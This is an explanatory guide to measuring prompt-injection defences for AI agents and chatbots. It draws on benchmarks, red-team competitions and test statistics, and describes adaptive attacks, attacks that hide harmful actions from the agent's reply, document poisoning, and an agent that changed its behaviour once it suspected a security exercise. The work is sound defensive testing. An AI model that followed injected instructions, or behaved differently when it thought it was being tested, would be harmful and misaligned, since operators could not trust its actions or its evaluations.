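A simple defence can score almost perfectly because it is good or because the test is weak. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They tested a filter for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. The filter is a second language model that rewrites everything a tool returns, leaving out suspicious instructions, before the agent reads it. The table gives results on four public benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The last two columns show how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking.

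| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, filter | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| InjecAgent | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

In the abstract, the researchers claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the 16.3% figure contradicts this. They attribute the remaining failures to the benchmark, which counts some harmless actions as successful attacks.

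A perfect score is weak evidence that a defence is good if bad defences can easily get one too. Suppose that half of all new defences are good and that 95% of the good ones pass a test. If 80% of the bad ones also pass, a defence that passes has a 54% chance of being good (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). If only 10% of the bad ones pass, the chance is 90%. These numbers are invented, but the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke suggest that the usual fixed tests are closer to the first case.

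One way to judge a test is to run it on an agent with no defence. InjecAgent's attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-4o only 8.3% of the time, so a defence that did nothing would appear to stop more than 90% of them. Agent Security Bench made attacks look too successful, because it forced the attacker's tools on the agent and then counted their use as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

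The share of ordinary tasks an agent completes is as informative as the share of attacks that succeed. On τ-bench, an existing injection detector matched the new filter by cutting attack success to 0%, but the agent then completed only 6.9% of its ordinary tasks, which puts the detector close to the reject-all baseline in practice.

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same defence against increasingly strong attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this in a simulated workplace chat system, one part of the AgentDojo benchmark. They started with the benchmark's own attacks, then used seven new attack templates, and finally had a language model revise each failed attack up to ten times using feedback from the defence. They compared their filter with an earlier one that also used a language model to find and remove injections.

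| Attacks tried so far | New filter | Earlier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own attacks | 0% | 8.0% |
| Plus new templates | 12.5% | 72.0% |
| Plus adaptive revision | 30.0% | 75.5% |

The benchmark was too easy for both filters and did not show the large difference between them. The new filter is clearly better, although 30% is far from perfect security. Most of the earlier filter's failures came from the templates, before any adaptive revision. So a fixed test can be informative if its attacks are good enough, but someone has to keep replacing them.

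The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, made a similar comparison with a single model. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one AgentDojo environment. The best attack that the testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, measured on tasks they had not used to develop it. It also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

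Repetition made a difference even without new wording. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks once each, the average success rate was 57%. After 25 attempts at each, it was 80%. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.57 and k at 25, this is practically 100%. The measured 80% is lower because the agent did some tasks readily and others seldom or never. An operator therefore cannot tell from an average over many tasks how likely the agent is to carry out the most dangerous one. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since tricking an agent into sending a harmless email matters far less than tricking it into running malicious software.

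Making the fixed list of attacks longer is not a reliable fix. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may be one attack repeated many times.

### Results for models released since late 2025

Newer models resist injection much better, but success rates still depend on the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from the LLMail-Inject competition to models that had not been part of it. GPT-5 followed the emails' instructions 22.8% of the time, although attacks on it in earlier agent benchmarks had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

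A larger competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, tested 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and keep the agent's reply from revealing it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not consistently safer.

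Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. That holds for the information attackers had but not for their skill, because the success rates average everyone's attempts, including beginners', and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Successes also accumulated steadily throughout the competition, with no sign that competitors were running out of ideas.

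Anthropic's published figures show that the same model's resistance to attack can vary greatly with the setting. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With additional safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

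By July the results were far better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and it doesn't show how the model would do in other kinds. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which means that about one indirect injection in 35 worked.

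PromptArmor, a security company, says its benchmark *FrontierBreach* is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial reason to stress that its attacks work. But if the claim is right, the model gets a perfect score on every other benchmark at least partly because those tests miss attacks that work.

Developers have responded by renewing the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, lists six rounds of the Gray Swan competition between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest, with large prizes, to attack agents set up the way companies run them.

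### What a breakable defence is still worth

Most attackers are less patient than a research team. Nearly all the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a few dozen templates. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, even though every detector they tested failed against a determined attacker.

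A defence may therefore prevent most attacks without preventing most of the harm. Suppose that 1,000 people attack a chatbot in a year, of whom 950 try a copied attack once and 50 keep adapting. With no defence, half of the first group and all of the second succeed, for a total of 525 successes. A defence that stops 99% of the copied attacks but only 10% of the adaptive attackers reduces the total to about 55. If every success costs the operator the same, the defence has prevented about 90% of the harm. But if a successful copied attack costs $10, for an embarrassing screenshot, and a successful adaptive one costs $10,000, for stolen documents, the total cost falls only from about $505,000 to $450,000, or 11%.

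The number of attempts an attacker needs also matters. In LLMail-Inject, attackers needed an average of 506 attempts to get past the judge, compared with 89 for the text classifier. An operator has a good chance of noticing 500 hostile messages sent to a public chatbot, but gets no such warning if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the same software.

One person can find an attack and thousands can copy it, so the argument from low effort is also wrong to assume that each attacker has to do the adapting. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A defence shared by thousands of websites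 is especially exposed, because an attack that succeeds on one site may work on all the rest.

Language models are further reducing the effort of attacking. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a summary of competitors' techniques. The model received no feedback and did not revise its attacks, yet 90 of them worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

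## How should a chatbot be tested before and after release?

An operator should test a chatbot with both attacks and ordinary questions before release, and keep checking it against real traffic afterwards. Most tests contain a far larger share of attacks than a working chatbot receives, so the operator has to use a defence's test scores to estimate how many visitors it would affect before judging whether it is worth having.

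### From test scores to refused visitors

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared two detectors on 150 legitimate vaccine questions and 150 messages from the 4chan raid. A Gaussian mixture model trained on simulated attacks refused 48 of the 4chan messages and 16 of the legitimate questions. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, refused 89 of the 4chan messages and 24 of the legitimate questions. GPT-4o classified 215 of the 300 correctly, and the Gaussian mixture model classified 182 correctly.

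Suppose that a chatbot receives 10,000 questions, that 5% of them are out-of-domain, and that both detectors keep the same error rates.

| | Gaussian mixture | GPT-4o | No detector | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain questions refused, of 500 | 160 | 297 | 0 | 500 |
| Legitimate questions refused, of 9,500 | 1,013 | 1,520 | 0 | 9,500 |
| Share of refusals that are justified | 13.6% | 16.3% | – | 5.0% |
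| Accuracy | 86.5% | 82.8% | 95.0% | 5.0% |

Accuracy now ranks the two detectors in the opposite order, and a chatbot with no detector is more accurate than with either. A more useful measure is the number of legitimate questions refused for each out-of-domain question stopped, which is 6.3 for the Gaussian mixture and 5.1 for GPT-4o. Such a detector is worth having only if answering an out-of-domain question does at least five or six times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one.

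That seems doubtful for the vaccine chatbot. The Gaussian mixture let through 102 of the 4chan messages, and raters gave the chatbot's answers to them an average of 4.34 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.39 for its answers to the legitimate questions that the Gaussian mixture accepted. The balance could be quite different for a chatbot that gives advice about combining medicines, where one unsupported answer might injure somebody.

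The share of refusals that are justified follows from three numbers:

justified share = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of questions that are out of domain, d is the share of out-of-domain questions that the detector refuses, and f is the share of legitimate questions that it refuses. For the Gaussian mixture, d is 0.32 and f is 0.107.

The 5% is an assumption, and some chatbots receive many more unanswerable questions. *Towards Reliable Agents* (Wang, Harjono and Lawrence, 2025) describes a RAG chatbot that answered students' questions about a computer science course. In 2023, teaching assistants judged 21.5% of the questions invalid, meaning unanswerable. In 2024, they judged 13.5% of 451 questions invalid. The next table applies the formula to these and other figures.

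| Out-of-domain share of questions | Justified refusals, Gaussian mixture | Justified refusals, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 16.3% |
| 13.5% | 31.9% | 36.7% |
| 21.5% | 45.1% | 50.4% |
| 50%, as in the test | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| 90%, as in a heavy raid | 96.4% | 97.1% |

The real share also depends on how strictly the operator defines "answerable". The teaching assistants thought the knowledge base needed more material to answer 86.3% of the 2024 questions accurately. By that standard, most of the students' questions were at least partly out of domain.

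Even in a raid, when nearly all refusals are justified, the Gaussian mixture would still turn away about one legitimate visitor in nine.

These projections rest on unusual questions. The legitimate questions had been reworded by GPT-4o and were probably harder to recognise than what most visitors type. The out-of-domain questions all came from a raid, so a detector might do better or worse on an innocent out-of-domain question, such as one about antibiotics.

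### How much a small test can show

A test result also has a margin of error, because another sample of messages would have given a somewhat different score. For a score p on n independent messages, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Refusing all 201 hand-labelled 4chan messages gave a score of 76.6%. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true figure for similar messages could be anywhere from 71% to 82%. The highest-scoring detector that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried on these messages, a version of the rectangle rule, reached 77.1%. It classified only one more message correctly than refusing every message did, which is no evidence that it is better. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,700 messages.

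The margin of error widens when a tester looks at each kind of message separately. Only 47 of the 201 messages were answerable, so if a detector accepts half of them, the margin on that rate is about 14 percentage points. The projection of 1,013 false refusals in 10,000 questions for the Gaussian mixture is based on 16 mistakes in 150, so the true number could plausibly be from 540 to 1,480.

Even these margins are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the messages are independent, and people who attack a chatbot tend to repeat themselves. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, describes inviting readers of a site for programmers to trick an AI agent into revealing a secret. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If a detector catches one of those, it will probably catch most of the others.

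Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of messages from each person, and ρ measures how alike the results for one person's messages are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose each raider wrote ten of the 201 messages and ρ is 0.3. The effective sample is then only 54 messages, and the margin grows from 6 points to 11. Mixed models, a family of statistical methods, can handle such groupings in more complicated tests. NIST applied these methods to results from 22 language models and found that the methods often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

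The formula still treats the raiders as independent of each other, although people on a message board read and copy one another's posts. More messages from the same raid would give a more precise estimate of how a detector handles that raid. They would help little in predicting how it would handle the next one, because they are a sample of only one raid, and the next might come from a different community with a different aim.

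### The case for simulated attacks

Simulated attacks can't replace real ones, but before launch an operator can test only with simulations and with attacks already made on other chatbots. VIRA had been public for about four weeks when it received the burst of toxic messages that Gretz and colleagues left out of their data. An operator who waited for real attacks before testing would have faced the first one with untested defences.

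Simulation is also cheap and repeatable. Irarrázaval's public challenge cost about $200 in model fees for the first 4,000 emails. The volume of messages also triggered Google's fraud detection, which suspended the agent's account for three days. A program can send hundreds of attacks to a private copy of a chatbot without such side effects. It can then repeat the same attacks after the operator's instructions are changed, so any difference in the results cannot be due to a change in the attackers' behaviour.

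The strongest argument is that logs can miss attacks that are rare but severe. If 10,000 logged questions include no attempt to steal customer records, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, since the approximate 95% upper limit is 3/n after n independent cases with no event. A chatbot that answers a million questions a year could therefore face up to about 300 such attempts. OWASP's *AI security testing* warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because they are rare.

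Testers can simulate such attacks safely. CAISI gave an agent command-line access to an isolated environment that stood in for a user's computer, then tested whether injected text could make it download and run a program from an untrusted address. CAISI also added tests for mass theft of files and for personalised phishing emails, and often got the agent to comply.

### Why records of real attacks are scarce

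Privacy is one obstacle, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and a hostile message may name someone else. Before releasing VIRA's dialogues, Gretz and colleagues masked names, locations, email addresses, phone numbers and birth dates. The *sharetrawl* collection contains 244,484 conversations that people had published from ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants. Its maintainers approve each access request by hand, and researchers must promise not to identify anyone and to delete any conversation that is later withdrawn.

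The *sharetrawl* maintainers say that other public collections of chatbot conversations often redact harmful or toxic output and lag live traffic by six to twelve months. Testers cannot use redacted data to measure how a detector handles the removed words. The *sharetrawl* collection keeps such material, but it consists of conversations that people chose to share, which are likely to be funnier or more outrageous than most. It also comes from general assistants, so it cannot show what people type into a shop's chatbot.

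Companies also have commercial reasons to keep attack logs secret, since a log could reveal what customers ask, which defences the company uses and how often they fail. OWASP (2026) says its latest list of top risks draws on thousands of real incidents, and it offers attack scenarios and advice based on them. These help an operator decide what to test, but measuring a detector's error rate requires the original messages.

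Dziemian and colleagues published the environment for their agent competition but withheld most of the attacks to avoid helping attackers. They released 95 that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and on no closed commercial model, about 1% of the 8,648 successful attacks. Developers received the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes received all of them. This compromise is sensible for safety, but the public sample leaves out the attacks that beat the best-defended models. Outsiders who test a defence only on those 95 will probably overrate it, although they can ask for an evaluation on a larger private set.

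Irarrázaval published his full attack log in 2026. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions, and none of the 1,600 senders extracted the secret in 4,000 emails. By June, according to Willison (2026), the total had reached 6,000 attempts and $500 in fees, and the secret had still not leaked. These were staged attacks by people who had accepted an invitation. Even so, few operators have released anything comparable.

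The log is encouraging about strong models, but the experiment had two flaws that a tester should avoid. First, after about 500 emails, the agent noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise, and it began to skip messages that looked like injections. Later attackers therefore faced a more cautious agent than the first ones. Second, the experiment didn't measure how the agent handled ordinary email, and an agent that ignored its whole inbox would have protected the secret equally well. When somebody congratulated the agent on the experiment's popularity, it replied that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets.

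### Before release

Official guidance on testing is still being developed. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026, on a draft guide to testing language models. In August, ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, reported that NIST had drafted a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. OWASP has the most detailed advice for RAG systems. It recommends listing every route by which text can enter the chatbot and reporting any untested route as a finding, because its safety is unknown.

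With that list, an operator can work through six steps:

1. Report the share of legitimate questions accepted and the share of attacks stopped as separate figures, beside the scores for refusing everything and for answering everything. A combined score depends on the mixture of messages in the test, which will differ from the mixture in use.
2. Include legitimate questions in new wording, preferably written by people who have not seen the originals. A detector can score well by recognising near-copies of its training questions, as the ball rule did. Awkward but legitimate questions belong in the set too, such as hostile-sounding doubts about vaccines.
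3. Keep whole sources of attacks, and the most recent attacks, out of training. If a tester splits one collection at random, the detector sees close relatives of the test attacks during training. David C gives a related warning about filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a message in endless ways.
4. Send the messages through the complete application, with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions that visitors will use. A test of the model alone would have missed the plugins that accept forged histories. It would also leave out filters that might have stopped an attack.
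5. Let some testers revise their attacks after each refusal, because fixed attacks can make a weak defence look almost perfect. OWASP suggests continuing until the testers have spent as much effort as the likely attacker would. That might be a few minutes for someone who wants free programming help and several days for someone who wants customer records. The testers should record how many attempts each success took.
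6. Run each attack several times from a fresh start, and report how often it works. A single run will miss an attack that succeeds one time in ten 90% of the time, but 20 runs will all miss it only about 12% of the time. A fresh start also prevents the growing suspicion that affected Irarrázaval's agent.

OWASP warns that a safeguard that holds on the first message may fail by the tenth. Testers should therefore test whole conversations separately, including some attacks that build up gradually.

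An automated test also needs a reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded. OWASP's example pairs a request for John's phone number with a check for any series of digits. On the clinic's chatbot, that check would raise a false alarm if the answer was "at least 21 days". Searching for the actual number would work better. People or a second model have to judge answers that no simple pattern can identify.

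### Documents, permissions and tools

A chatbot can pass a poisoning test, in which a tester plants a false passage, either because the model resisted the passage or because the search never retrieved it. OWASP therefore advises testers to add the document by a route an attacker could use, such as a customer review or a wiki edit, and to check whether the search returns it before judging the model's reply. Some of the planted documents should be only loosely related to the question, because a search can retrieve unexpected passages.

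A chatbot that searches private documents needs a test that bypasses the language model. The tester queries the search index directly with different users' credentials and checks that each user receives only passages they are allowed to read. OWASP considers a search that returns a forbidden passage a failure, even if the model leaves it out of its answer. Keeping the documents private would then depend on the model withholding such passages every time.

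A tester can also send a forbidden request, such as a refund to a stranger's account, directly to the tools that carry out the chatbot's actions. If the tools accept it, the operator's instructions to the model are the only protection, and an injection may override them.

A cache can also keep answers based on documents that have since been deleted or corrected. The course chatbot that Wang and colleagues ran reused an earlier answer whenever a new question was at least 95% similar to an old one, and it answered 20.84% of questions this way. Such a system could keep giving an outdated answer after the operator corrected the document it came from. The tester should change a document, ask about it again and confirm that the answer changes.

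The operator must then decide whether the results are good enough. OWASP treats a test as failed if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and tells operators to assume that attackers already know the published attacks. Operators can judge a chatbot more leniently if an alert would let staff quickly limit the damage. David C writes that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, so a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP also advises designers in its latest list to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can do when it does.

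### After release

The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the documents. A new model may follow planted instructions that the old one ignored. New documents can make the test's labels wrong, as VIRA's growing list of concerns would have done, because the chatbot may now be able to answer a question labelled unanswerable. A detector that still refused that question would be marked correct on the old test.

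Reading a random sample of live traffic can reveal problems that prepared tests cannot. The sample has to include accepted messages as well as refused ones. In the example with 10,000 questions, the Gaussian mixture accepts 8,827, including 340 that are out-of-domain and would never be found by reading only the refusals. A random sample of 500 accepted messages would contain about 19 of these, enough for a rough estimate. A random sample of 200 refusals would contain about 173 legitimate questions.

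*sharetrawl* used this method to check a filter that selects conversations for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to assess for harm. The stronger model assessed a sample of 2,000 conversations that the filter had not selected and flagged one as harmful. At that rate, the filter would have missed about 76 harmful conversations among the 151,783 it did not select, with an upper limit of 429. The stronger model also makes mistakes, so an operator should have people label at least part of the sample.

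Sampling a fixed number of messages each month works better than sampling a fixed percentage. After some filtering, the VIRA data that Gretz and colleagues analysed contain 6,305 messages from July 2021 but only 398 from the following April. A 1% sample would have yielded 63 messages in the first month and four in the last. Raids need a separate sample, because a burst of abuse could crowd ordinary questions out of the monthly sample or be missed altogether.

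Random samples are too slow to catch an attack in progress. David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, and investigating failed attempts to use tools. An attacker will probably need several tries, so investigating these failures can reveal an attack before it succeeds. But a full log also contains everything visitors have confided. The medical chatbot that stored its conversations without a password let anyone download months of patients' questions. The operator should therefore restrict access to the log, delete old entries and include the log in the security tests.
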